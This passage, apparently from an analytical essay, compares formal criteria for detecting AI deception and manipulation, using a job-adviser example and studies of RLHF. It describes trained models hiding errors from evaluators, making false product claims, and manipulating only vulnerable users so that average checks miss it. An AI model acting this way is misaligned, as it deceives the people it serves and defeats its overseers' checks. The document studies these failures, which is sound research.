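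An ideal reasoner who knew the assistant's policy would treat a silent log as proof of a hidden failure, much as a sceptical Mara treats a missing testimony as a glad one. Apparent and true returns would then be equal. But suspicion also causes harm when the evaluator doesn't know the policy. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and she is 90% sure a silent log hides a failure. Stopping after the drivers is still worth 1, but it looks to her like −4.4. RLHF then produces overjustification by selecting an attempt to install CUDA with any errors left visible, which is worth −2.5 on average but shows her that the assistant is hiding nothing.

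Lang and colleagues also gave the learning algorithm a correct model of what the evaluator saw and believed. The algorithm then found the best policy in three of four test cases, but in the table's example, the assistant still hid its errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the algorithm can't learn from the evaluator's choices how she values each kind of success separately.

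Their model does not quite cover Mara's case because it leaves out systems that tell people the outcome directly, such as an asset manager that falsely assures you your investments are growing. Even if we add such statements, deceptive inflation fits only one of the two lies about her jobs. The lie that B pays 7 makes her overestimate what she is getting by 2.1, while the lie that A pays 4 misleads her only about what she gave up. Training rewards the second lie if people rate advice by comparing their situation with the one they think they avoided, which seems to me a natural way to rate it.

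### What trained and deployed models do

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied a setting closer to Mara's, in which the user acts on what the assistant tells her. A shopper needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the assistant can see which of three products has it. Her true utility is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys a product without the feature. If she buys one with the feature, her utility is at most 1, and less if a cheaper one also has it. When the researchers trained small Llama models on simulated shoppers' immediate ratings, the shoppers' satisfaction rose but their true utility fell below zero.

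They then tested two trained models on 200 people. One model had been trained on simulated shoppers' immediate ratings, and the other on ratings given after the shoppers had seen the outcome of a purchase. People who used the first model gave it 3.74 out of 5 just after deciding, but only 2.65 once they learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Their average true utility was −0.16, which is worse than buying nothing, and the regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64%. People who used the second model rated it 3.69 at first and 3.71 afterwards, with an average true utility of 0.43 and a regret rate of 23%.

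Delaying the rating helps because the assistant's claims can't alter the outcome the rater sees. But buyers in the study learned only about the item they had bought, and people who bought nothing learned nothing further. Feedback this limited would expose the lie that B pays 7, but not the lie that A pays 4, because the rater wouldn't see the job she turned down. The researchers also ran a version of training in which raters had full information about outcomes, but real users rarely get that.

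A false claim is deceptive only if the speaker doesn't believe it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, therefore compared a model's claims with the information it had been given. When that information showed that a product lacked the desired feature, Llama-3-8b still claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before RLHF and 67.9% after. When it had no information about the feature, it made the claim in 20.9% of cases before and 84.5% after. When the claim was correct, it made it in 87.5% of cases before and 97.8% after. Because the model now made the claim in most cases whether or not it was true, a shopper could learn much less from it.

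The researchers estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and concluded that it had mostly stopped reporting the truth rather than lost track of it. Those probabilities measure belief only indirectly. Where the model had no information, its claims are clearer evidence of indifference to the truth than of lying.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* warned in 2024 that ordinary training could teach models to convince people of wrong answers without any developer intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. A developer who checked average behaviour could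 easily miss the manipulation.

The evidence from deployed systems is less direct. Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorting the user's picture of reality in fewer than one in a thousand Claude conversations. Among user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. A preference model, which scores responses during training, also sometimes gave the riskier response a higher score, even though its developers had trained it to reward honesty. Some users adopted and acted on conspiracy theories that the assistant confirmed.

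These ratings are what one would expect if the incentive in the shopping experiments also exists outside the laboratory, but they don't show that users approved because they had been misled. People who like being agreed with might give a thumbs-up whether or not they had been misled, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that some may simply want to defer. The incentive's effect on current assistants is harder to judge because developers now combine human feedback with other training signals.

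### False beliefs that cost nothing

When the adviser says that A pays 7, Mara believes something false but takes A anyway and loses nothing. That result depends on her options. If she is offered job C a week later, and C is worth 5.8 to her, she will switch because she still thinks A is worth 5.5, and she will lose 0.4. A false belief that changes no decision today can change one later, and the person who told the lie usually can't foresee which decision it will affect.

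Definitions of deception treat such cases differently. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) counts a signal as deceptive only if the receiver's resulting action brings the sender an actual or potential benefit. If Mara takes A, the adviser earns no commission, so the lie about a salary of 7 would count only if it might benefit the adviser later. Unlike many other definitions, the survey's doesn't require intent.

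A white lie can do harm when someone acts on it. Suppose Mara asks the adviser about her interview presentation, which is dull, and the adviser says it is good. If the interview is already over, she enjoys the compliment and loses nothing. If the interview is tomorrow, she may skip the revision that would have got her the job. She is equally pleased in both cases when she rates the answer, so training on immediate ratings can't teach an assistant to tell only the harmless lie.

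Some false statements help the listener. Suppose an old advertisement has convinced Mara that A pays 4, and the adviser tells her that it pays 9. A actually pays 8, so the adviser's statement is false, but it reduces her error from 4 to 1. She takes A and ends up 1.3 better off than if the adviser had said nothing. Exaggeration can even produce an accurate belief. If the salary is 8 and Mara assumes that every recruiter inflates salaries by a quarter, a recruiter who says 10 leaves her believing 8, while one who says 8 leaves her believing 6.4.

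A test that checks each sentence for truth would flag the helpful recruiter and pass the misleading one. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) avoids this by proposing a measure called belief misalignment, which compares the listener's beliefs with the truth on each feature she cares about. The score can be negative, to account for statements that move her closer to the truth. It would still count an error about A's salary that changed no decision, so it does not measure loss.

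A liar can also be wrong about the facts. Suppose the adviser believes that A pays 8 and tells Mara that it pays 4, but the employer cut the salary to 4 that morning. Mara now has a true belief, and B really is the better job for her. This is still deception under the survey's definition, because the definition compares her belief with the adviser's belief and not with the truth. But the adviser has done her no harm if harm is measured by her loss.

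### Whether deception is a harm in itself

Suppose again that Mara hears that A pays 7, takes A, and never gets another offer. One answer is that the lie didn't harm her, because she has the job she would have had anyway and her first payslip is higher than she expected. On this view, people object to lies because lies often lead to bad decisions, and one can account for that by counting the decisions a false belief might still affect. The adviser may have acted wrongly by taking a risk with her interests, but a person can be put at risk without being harmed.

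The other answer is that people care about not being deceived, whatever the consequences. The philosopher Thomas Nagel made a similar point about a man whose friends betray him behind his back. Nagel thought it natural to say that discovering the betrayal upsets the man because the betrayal was already bad for him. If only the discovery were bad for him, it would be hard to explain why it upsets him.

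The factored model allows either answer. If Mara minds being deceived, her reward function contains a penalty for it, and even the lie that changed no decision lowers her return by that amount. The penalty r in Lang and colleagues' example is of this kind. It accounts for all of the true loss there, since the average return is 3 for hiding errors and 3.5 for logging them, and the gap is half of r. If r were zero, the assistant's behavior would still meet their definition of deceptive inflation, but the evaluator would be no worse off.

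Sharma and colleagues seem ambivalent about whether false beliefs harm a person in themselves or only through the actions they cause. Their framework counts inaccurate beliefs as disempowering whether or not the person acts on them, but their reason is that such beliefs can lead people to do things they later regret.

Adding a penalty for deception to everyone's reward function would go too far, because people mind some deceptions more than others. Mara might be glad that her friends lied about a surprise party but furious that an adviser lied about a salary she never needed to know. The size of the penalty depends on her values, and her ratings are a poor guide to it because she can't complain about a lie she hasn't noticed. A developer could instead ask her beforehand which kinds of falsehood she would mind.

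## Criteria that measure change in values

A developer who can estimate a user's values could compare them before and after she talks to an assistant, and treat a large change as a warning. The developer wouldn't have to judge whether the new values are better, but would need to estimate how her values would have changed without the assistant, since Mara might have come to care less about pay that month anyway.

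### Departure from what would have happened anyway

Carroll and colleagues use a no-action baseline, meaning how the person would have developed had the AI done nothing. In their DR-MDP, let ξ^θ = (θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1}) be the sequence of her values over H steps, and let π_noop be the policy of doing nothing at every step. They define three things:

- Natural reward evolution: the probability distribution P(ξ^θ | π_noop) over those sequences.
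- Influence: a policy π influences the person's values if P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop).
- Incentive for influence: an objective creates one if every policy that is optimal for it influences her values.

Left alone, Mara and the second user both stay at 0.7.

| Case | w without the adviser | w with the adviser | Change | Verdict | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected truth | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | flag | flag |
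| False statement | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | permit | flag |
| Balanced truth | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | flag | permit |

The definition gets one case right out of three.

The baseline can change over time. If five years of long hours would have changed Mara's values, an AI that kept them at 0.7 would be influencing her, even though her values stayed the same. Inaction is also hard to define for an adviser who has just been asked a question, since a sceptical listener can learn from silence. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define in practice, but reply that where it is especially hard, developers should be even more careful about influence.

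Oddly, under this definition of an incentive, preventing Mara's adviser from lying can give it an incentive to influence her values. Suppose the adviser can either show her the selected testimonies or tell her the lie, and earns the same commission both ways. Both policies are optimal, but the lie leaves w unchanged. Not every optimal policy influences her values, so the commission creates no incentive for influence. If the developer then prevents the adviser from lying, only the testimonies remain, and the incentive appears. A developer who looked only for incentives to change values would therefore be more worried by the adviser that can't lie.

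An adviser with no commission can also have such an incentive. Suppose a developer trains it to keep Mara as satisfied as possible with her job over many years, judged by whatever values she holds at the time. At w = 0.7, its best option is job A, worth 6.2. If it could teach her to care only about pay, A would be worth 8. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for models with two reward functions and a one-way change between them. If the average long-run reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, influencing the person becomes optimal once the AI plans far enough ahead.

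Making the AI short-sighted removes some of these plans, but not the ones that are rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click today but loses users' trust later, so a recommender that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. Mara's adviser is also rewarded immediately, because it gets its commission as soon as she takes job B.

The definition misses the lie only if θ is read narrowly, to exclude beliefs. If θ includes beliefs, the definition flags the lie, but it also flags a true warning of a pay cut and a correction of the old advertisement that convinced Mara that A pays 4. A message then passes only if it tells her nothing she would not have learned at the same moment anyway, so the definition flags teaching too.

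Developers who learn θ from people's feedback may end up with this wide version even if they don't want it. Dandekar (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, reports a study in which people's beliefs about what an agent could do significantly affected which of its behaviours they preferred, and simple interventions changed those beliefs. A company could therefore appear to have changed its evaluators' values by briefing them differently.

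### Penalising unnatural changes

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) turned the comparison with a baseline into a measure that developers could use in training. It proposes that designers who can't define a good change in preferences can still list some changes they trust, called "safe shifts", and measure how far a recommender takes people from them.

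In their model, a user with preferences u_t gets a value of u_t · x_t from an item x_t. At each step the recommender offers her a list of items, she picks one, and her preferences change. The researchers can't observe her preferences, so they assume a formula for how preferences produce choices and train a neural network on past lists and choices to predict what she will prefer next. They can then simulate how users would change under a recommender that nobody has deployed yet. The departure from a safe shift is

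Σ E[u_t · x_t − u_t^safe · x_t], summed over the steps t.

This is how much higher her chosen items rate by the preferences the recommender gave her than by those she would have had under the safe shift.

The two candidates for u^safe are the user's initial preferences and her "natural" preferences. Ideally, her natural preferences would be those she would develop if she could see and take in all the available content. Nobody can collect data on such a user, so the researchers instead use the preferences she would develop with a recommender that picks items at random.

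With that substitution, Mara's natural weight on pay would be about 0.6 instead of 0.7, because an adviser that picked testimonies at random would show her a roughly balanced set. The second user's natural weight would be about 0.5. We can then score job B, which both users take, by their actual values and by each baseline.

| Case | Value of B by her final values | Departure from initial values | Departure from values after random testimonies |
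|---|---|---|---|
| Selected truth | 5.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| False statement | 4.9 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Balanced truth | 5.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

With random selection as the baseline, the measure flags the selected testimonies and permits the balanced ones. It still permits the lie. (The negative number appears because Mara would have liked B more if she had read a fair sample of testimonies. The formula doesn't treat a change that makes her chosen items look worse as a departure.)

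This is the best result so far, but it depends mostly on the baseline. A random draw is about as one-sided as the pool it comes from, so it would not be a fair baseline if job B's employer had collected the testimonies. The measure distinguishes Mara from the second user because someone has already decided what counts as an unbiased selection.

The researchers also trained recommenders to avoid such departures. Their objective scores each chosen item by the user's current, initial and natural preferences and adds the three scores, with equal weights in the experiments. They tested it on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. The users started near 130° and tended to move towards preferences that they expected to be easy to satisfy. When their preferences were near 80° or 270°, their choices were more predictable, which let a recommender earn more engagement. The table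 gives the average totals for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

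The far-sighted recommender without a penalty got the most engagement by shifting users to preferences that were easy to serve. Its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by the users' initial preferences. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The researchers describe that reduction as slight, though a company that depends on engagement might disagree.

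The penalised recommenders were designed to maximise this sum, so a higher sum is expected. The method faces a harder test when the designer has to estimate how users change. When trained on a learned model of users, the penalised far-sighted recommender had a true sum of 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. The learned model ranked the two correctly, but its estimate for the unpenalised one was 7.17, more than twice the true sum. Carroll and colleagues also say that they chose a setting in which a far-sighted recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real users' preferences probably depend on beliefs about the world in ways their simulated users' preferences did not.

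The method infers preferences from choices, so it could mistake a change in Mara's beliefs for a change in her values. If she took job B because of the lie, the method would infer that her weight on pay had fallen below 5/9 and flag a shift. It would do the same if she took job B after hearing a true report of a pay cut. In practice, then, the penalty may catch some lies, but for the same reason that the wide reading of θ does, and it would penalize teaching in the same way.

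Using a person's initial preferences as the safe ones carries a different risk, which Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, call value lock-in. In their model, each user has values V, and her assistant has a model M of those values. At every step M closes a fraction λ of the gap to V. The user meanwhile moves a fraction α of the way towards M, because she relies on the assistant, and a fraction k of the way towards E, the values that suit current circumstances. If we leave out random exploration and the influence of other people, and let E move at a steady speed v, these rules imply that the user eventually trails E by

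(v / k) × (1 + α / λ).

Without the assistant's influence, she would trail by v / k. If α is twice λ, she trails by three times as much, even though the assistant only adjusts to match her. She may not notice, because in the model people use an assistant more when M is close to V, whether or not either is close to E. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

The model can count falling behind as a loss because it assumes that some values fit the circumstances best. Nobody knows how much weight Mara should give to pay. But the model shows that an assistant can hold people back by continuing to serve their old values, and a penalty for departing from those values would reward this.

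### Removing the reason to change someone

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) remove an AI's incentive to change a person, rather than limiting how much it changes them. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward function for and easy to harm through deliberate action. One of their examples is a person's political beliefs.

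Their construction starts from a causal graph, with arrows running from the AI's action to the things it affects and from there to its reward. For a single decision, such a graph allows an incentive to control a variable Z exactly when some path of arrows runs from the action through Z to the reward. The AI's training can therefore ignore those paths. The designer picks a default action ā, works out the value Z_ā that the delicate variable would have taken after it, and scores each possible action a by

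the expected reward if the AI does a but Z behaves as it would have after ā.

Everything that isn't delicate responds to a as usual.

In their simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1, because the ice cream will have melted by the time the agent arrives. The short way is worth 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the designer declares the person's position delicate, the agent calculates as though the person will stay on the path whatever it does. Pushing then gains it nothing, so it takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

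Mara's adviser can earn its commission by influencing either her values or her beliefs, and the outcome depends on which of the two the developer declares delicate.

Suppose the adviser's scoring holds her values fixed. It scores the testimonies as if w would stay at 0.7, so it expects her to take job A even after seeing them and has no reason to show them. It can still earn the commission by lying, because the lie works by changing her beliefs, so an adviser willing to use either method will now lie.

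If the developer declares only Mara's beliefs delicate, the lie no longer earns reward, but the testimonies still do. If her beliefs and values are both delicate, no message earns reward. This stops both kinds of manipulation, but it also affects an adviser rewarded for helping her. When the old advertisement has convinced her that A pays 4, correcting it would move her from a job worth 4.9 to one worth 6.2, but the correction appears to achieve nothing because the calculation holds her beliefs fixed. The adviser could still earn reward by booking her interview, but not by telling her anything.

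Whether this approach permits the balanced-truth case depends on why the adviser showed the testimonies. If the adviser follows a fixed rule of showing everything it has, the change in the second user's values is a side effect, which the approach allows. If it shows everything because it expects her to switch to B, the path-specific calculation would remove that reason. Declaring both parts delicate can therefore give the right verdict on all three cases, but it also means objecting to a teacher who wants her pupils to learn.

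Removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences doesn't prevent it from changing them. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users come to like whatever they see more of. Declaring users' preferences delicate slowed but didn't stop their drift, and didn't meaningfully reduce accuracy. Preferences drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. An accurate recommender keeps showing people the topics they already like, which strengthens those preferences even if it has no incentive to do so.

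For this reason, they say the method makes an agent safe only if the delicate variable is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do it much harm. They regard proving stability as an open problem. Mara's values might not be stable. An assistant that a developer had rewarded for interesting conversation could pick the six saddest testimonies because they make the best stories, and her weight on pay would still fall to 0.4, even though the assistant was not aiming to change it.

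Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit that shows how bad a side effect can be. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His assistant judges everything by the values he would have had without it, which are those of ambitious Derek, so it motivates him to write. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still judges by ambitious Derek's values. Carrying out the assistant's plan involved changing Derek's values, although the change itself did nothing to further its goal.

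### Asking every version of the person

Instead of choosing whose values count, Carroll and colleagues suggest requiring all of them to agree. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ.

Here EU_θ is the expected total reward as measured by the values θ, and θ is reachable if some policy could lead the person to hold it. Doing nothing always meets this condition. To avoid inaction when something better is available, the ParetoUD objective requires a policy that is Pareto efficient among those that meet the condition, meaning that no other policy among them is better by one version of the person's values and at least as good by all the others.

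All three of our cases fail the test. In each, the user takes B when she would otherwise have taken A, even though B is worth 4.9 and A is worth 6.2 by her initial values. The criterion therefore rules out both kinds of manipulation, but also the balanced testimonies.

The result also depends on whether the scores use the facts or Mara's beliefs about them. After the lie, she thinks A is worth 3.4, so by her beliefs B is an improvement. The same is true at w = 0.4 and w = 0.6, so the lie passes.

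Unambiguous desirability can permit a policy that changes a user's values, even though it rejects the policy in the second user's case. If Mara had seen the balanced testimonies, her weight on pay would have fallen to 0.6 and she would still have taken A. Every version of her gets the same job as under inaction, so the policy passes. The second user's case fails only because she acts on her new values and the result is worse by her old ones.

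Some lies meet the condition even when the scores use the facts. Suppose a third job pays as much as A and has more free time, 3 instead of 2. Whatever weight Mara puts on pay, the third job is at least as good as A. An adviser that lied about A to get her to take the third job would meet the condition, because the condition depends only on the outcome. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. Their reward functions can't directly express preferences about how one's own values change, so Mara can object to being influenced only by giving the influencing action a low reward.

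The test also becomes stricter as the AI becomes more persuasive. If the adviser could turn Mara into someone who hated having time to herself, that person's values would be reachable and she would veto the third job, even if the adviser never used this ability. Perhaps a very persuasive AI should be this restricted, but it could end up unable to recommend anything.

Carroll and colleagues say that in many settings, inaction will be the only policy that passes. When nothing an AI can do is unambiguously good, they suggest asking whether to build it at all.

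### Two cases with the same mathematics

Bob, the potential conspiracy theorist, and Diana, the tired woman with the AI trainer, have the same DR-MDP. Besides the scores of −100 and 100 for influence, it gives inaction a score of 10 per step by their original values and −100 by their changed ones. If the AI stops influencing them, they return to their original values.

Over three steps, influencing Bob and Diana at every step scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 by the values they hold at the time, compared with 30 for doing nothing. It scores −300 by their original values and 300 by their changed values. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including ParetoUD, that differ in whose values they use. The table shows what each would lead the AI to do over three or more steps if Bob and Diana start with their original values.

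| Objective | How it scores what the AI does | Bob and Diana |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the values held at each step | Influence both |
| Final reward | By the values held at the end | Influence both |
| Initial reward | By the values held at the start | Leave both alone |
| Natural shifts reward | By the values they would have held without the AI | Leave both alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | By the values held at each step, considering only policies that don't influence values | Leave both alone |
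| Myopic reward | By current values, one step ahead | Leave both alone |
| Privileged reward | By one set of values that the designer chooses | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable set of values must accept it over inaction | Leave both alone |

No row in the table matches the view that the AI should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. A designer could privilege the original Bob and the energised Diana, but she would then be supplying the verdicts herself. To support their claim that structure alone may not settle such cases, Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that starts at random in one of the two situations. Any single objective will go wrong in at least one of them.

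One could reply that the rewards must be wrong, and that Bob's original values should penalize turning him into a conspiracy theorist heavily enough to outweigh any number of later steps. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his own rewards in response, and the two versions of Bob would keep raising them forever. Comparing rewards across different versions of a person is also controversial.

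They are less certain about Diana than their argument requires. In their assessment of the examples, they call nudging her hard to judge and leaving her alone roughly acceptable, since she may have good reasons for not wanting to be bothered. They assume only for the sake of argument that nudging her is right.

A more serious problem is that the two cases look identical partly because the model omits so much. Much of what changes in Bob is presumably his beliefs, and many of his new beliefs are false, whereas Diana's trainer needn't tell her anything false. If we move beliefs out of θ and into the state, as the narrow reading does, the two cases are no longer mathematically identical. Carroll and colleagues expect this objection and reply that a designer can't hope to include everything relevant or to learn it from people's feedback.

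Suppose the second user, like Mara, had moved to 0.4. Both women would have changed in the same way without believing anything false about the jobs, so including their beliefs in the state would not distinguish their cases. Mara's case is objectionable because of the testimonies she never saw, which cannot be detected from her final values.

Carroll and colleagues are therefore right about criteria based only on a person's values and how they change, but this doesn't mean that every formal criterion must fail. A model could also include what evidence the adviser had and what the adviser left out. Someone would still have to decide that leaving evidence out is wrong, but every definition of manipulation includes a decision like that.

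Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, use a richer model of the person, in which preferences have four layers: short-term wants, instrumental goals, identity and values. They also argue that systems which structure people's interactions are never neutral, which is a reason to doubt that any real assistant has a do-nothing policy to serve as the baseline. They think an AI should help keep the development of a person's preferences coherent, reflectively endorsed, epistemically grounded, bounded against manipulation and empowering. The requirement about manipulation assumes some way of recognising it.

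Sorting values into layers, with passing wants in one and lasting goals in another, might distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. If Diana has wanted to be fit for years, her reluctance on the sofa is a passing want that conflicts with a lasting goal, whereas Bob may have no lasting goal that favours his conversion. A designer would still have to decide that lasting goals outrank passing wants, which isn't always true. Someone who has planned to be a lawyer since childhood may learn more about what she wants from how she feels on a Monday morning than from the plan. Layers also would not distinguish Mara from the second user, because how much each of them cares about pay is in the same layer and changed in the same direction.

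## Criteria that measure false beliefs and worse decisions

Comparing Mara's values before and after she talks to the adviser can't reveal the lie about job A, because the lie doesn't change her values. A criterion that detects the lie has to be based on what the adviser told her, what she came to believe or what she then chose.

### Whether the statements are true

The simplest criterion is whether each statement was true. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines this for a sender who knows the state of the world and a receiver who doesn't. Some messages have an accepted meaning, which is a set of possible states. A message is true if the set contains the true state and a lie if it doesn't. It is the whole truth if the set contains only the true state. "Job A pays 4" is a lie, since the adviser knows that A pays 8. The six regretful testimonies are true but not the whole truth.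 A ban on lies therefore correctly forbids the false statement and permits the balanced truth, but it wrongly permits the selected truth.

A developer can apply this test without knowing how anyone will react to a statement. But the test counts ironic remarks as lies, along with inflated letters of recommendation that every reader discounts. Sobel's definition is still fairly close to ordinary usage. He describes a study in which Coleman and Kay wrote eight stories, one for each combination of whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false and whether the speaker meant to deceive. The four stories that readers most often called lies were those in which the speaker believed the statement was false.

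The test also needs words with agreed meanings. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, a post about signalling, describes a speaker who says "dog" while pointing to a dog four times out of five and to a tree the fifth time. A child could conclude that the speaker lies a fifth of the time, or that the word means "a dog with probability 0.8 and a tree with probability 0.2". The second reading seems to fit models of signalling better, and under it the speaker never lies. Many of an AI adviser's signals also lack an agreed meaning. If it puts job B at the top of a list, it has influenced Mara without asserting anything. By Sobel's definition, a message with no accepted meaning is neither true nor a lie.

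*Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons to look beyond literal truth. Speakers often have to leave things out because there is too much to say. True statements can mislead. A false statement can bring a badly informed listener closer to the truth, as when the adviser exaggerated a salary that Mara had underestimated. A statement further from the truth can also lead a listener to act in ways that better serve her own goals.

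### Whether the listener's beliefs become more accurate

A second criterion flags any message that moves the listener's beliefs further from the facts, even if the message is true. In an example from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, a seller truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms. The buyer, who needs many bedrooms, wrongly assumes the house has those too and goes to see it. Conversely, if a small house has many bedrooms, a seller who falsely calls it big may make the buyer's belief about the bedrooms more accurate.

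This criterion gives the same verdicts on the three cases as before. The lie makes Mara's belief about A's pay much less accurate, so the criterion flags it. The selected testimonies leave her with no false belief, because she allows for the selection.

A message can make beliefs more accurate and still lead to a worse choice. A critic in the online debate about explanation and manipulation illustrated this with a two-armed bandit. The gambler expects arm 1 to pay 1 on average and arm 2 to pay 2, and her uncertainty about each average has a standard deviation of 1. The true averages are 1/2 and 2/3. She is too optimistic about both arms but ranks them correctly, so she pulls arm 2. Then someone shows her many genuine results from arm 2. She learns that it pays about 2/3, still thinks that arm 1 pays 1, and switches to arm 1. Her total error has fallen from about 1.83 to 0.5, but she now earns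 an average of 1/2 per pull instead of 2/3.

If single payouts also have a standard deviation of 1, four results averaging 2/3 are enough to make her switch. A gambler who keeps playing will soon learn about arm 1 as well and switch back, but someone choosing a job or a house may not get another chance.

The same thing could happen to Mara. Suppose she thinks A pays 10 and B pays 7, when they really pay 8 and 4. She scores A at 7.6 and B at 7.0. If the adviser truthfully corrects only her belief about A, A's score falls to 6.2, and she takes B and loses 1.3. The adviser has said nothing false, and none of her beliefs has become less accurate. The critic thought doing this on purpose should count as manipulation.

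According to the paper that gave the bathroom example, more correct information always increases a buyer's expected reward if the features of the house are independent and the buyer believes the seller on average. These examples conflict with that claim. The gambler meets both conditions, since her two arms are independent and she believes what she sees. The claim can be right only if "expected reward" means the reward the listener expects before she hears the information. Measured by the facts, correcting one of the gambler's two errors made her decision worse, because the errors had been offsetting each other.

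Ward and colleagues prove a related result for causal models of games. If one agent truthfully signals something to another, and the signaller's decision doesn't otherwise affect the receiver's utility, the receiver gets the highest utility she can. The bandit case need not contradict this if the result assumes that the signal covers everything the receiver's choice depends on, because results from one arm don't cover all of that.

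### Value of information

The same debate included the suggestion that an assistant should share the facts most useful to its user. This suggestion relied on the value of information, which is how much a person can expect a fact to improve her decisions.

The critic who gave the bandit example had three objections. First, if manipulation means giving someone less useful information than one could, then telling her a truth that only makes her sad is manipulation, which doesn't seem right. Second, usefulness is a matter of degree, whereas manipulation seems different in kind from honest advice. Third, a person estimates the value of information before she has it, using her own beliefs. Because she can always ignore what she learns, her estimate is never negative, even if the adviser can see that the information will hurt her.

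Another participant replied that the value of information has to be subjective because people value different things. For example, learning whether a cake contains chocolate is worth more to someone who loves chocolate. The critic answered that the problem was using the measure to decide what to tell someone else.

The gambler's numbers support the critic. Before she sees any results, she expects to gain about 0.083 per pull from learning the true average of arm 2, since it might be below 1. She expects to gain exactly as much from learning the true average of arm 1, since it might be above 2. In fact, learning arm 2's average loses her 1/6 per pull, while learning arm 1's loses her nothing. An adviser who knew both averages could tell her the harmful fact, and by her own estimate it would be as good a choice as the harmless one.

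The adviser could instead use what it knows to calculate how much better or worse she will do once she has the information. The critic mentioned this option and disliked it, but regret is calculated in roughly this way.

### Regret

Abdulhai and colleagues explain their version with Sam, who is selling a house to Luca. Sam knows the features of the house and sends Luca a message about some of them. Luca starts with a prior belief and updates it using his idea of how Sam decides what to say, which may be wrong. He then takes whichever action has the highest expected reward by his new belief. Here, he decides whether to sign up for a showing. His regret has the same form as Mara's after the lie. It is the reward he would have got by acting on his prior belief, minus the reward he gets after hearing from Sam, and the true state of the house determines both. In a longer interaction, each reward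 is a sum over all the steps. Sam is deceptive if Luca's regret is positive, altruistic if it is negative and neutral if it is zero. (The printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, but the text calls Sam deceptive when regret is positive and when he lowers Luca's reward, and both can be true only with this order.)

A designer has to choose the reward. If the reward is whatever Luca wants from a house, the formula gives task regret, and if it is the accuracy of his beliefs, the formula gives belief regret, which is the accuracy criterion again. The lie about job A causes both kinds of regret. The results from arm 2 cause task regret of 1/6 per pull but no belief regret. A falsehood that changes no decision causes only belief regret.

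Regret depends on the true state, so judging a speaker by it can mean blaming them for bad luck. The honest check of A's finances always raises an alarm when a pay cut is coming and sometimes when one isn't. If Mara switches to B and no cut comes, her regret is 1.3, although she knew how often the alarm was false. A developer who looks at single outcomes will therefore treat every honest forecaster as deceptive now and then. If the cut does come, her regret is −1.5. Weighted by how often each happens, the two cancel, so the check leaves her no better or worse off on average. A developer who looks at averages will therefore call the adviser neutral, even though the adviser tuned the check to earn as many commissions as possible.

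### What people rate as deceptive

Abdulhai and colleagues tested their measure against the judgement of 50 people. Each person rated how deceptive 30 interactions were, from 1 (least) to 5. Ten were from a house sale, ten from a nutritionist's consultation and ten from small talk between two colleagues. A language model had turned the speakers' formal messages into ordinary sentences. The table gives the correlation between each measure and people's ratings.

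| Situation | Task regret | Belief regret | Both combined | GPT-4's own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutritionist | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Colleagues | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

Belief regret predicted people's ratings better than task regret in every situation, so people seem to care more about whether someone was misled than about how much worse his decision was as a result. The combined measure did best, but the researchers had fitted its weights by regression, which gives it an advantage over either part alone. It accounted for about half of the variation in ratings of the house sale but only about a seventh of the variation in ratings of the nutritionist. The researchers suspect that the nutritionist's conversations left people unsure how the listener would interpret them. People may also disagree about whether a nutritionist who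 fibs for a patient's own good is being deceptive.

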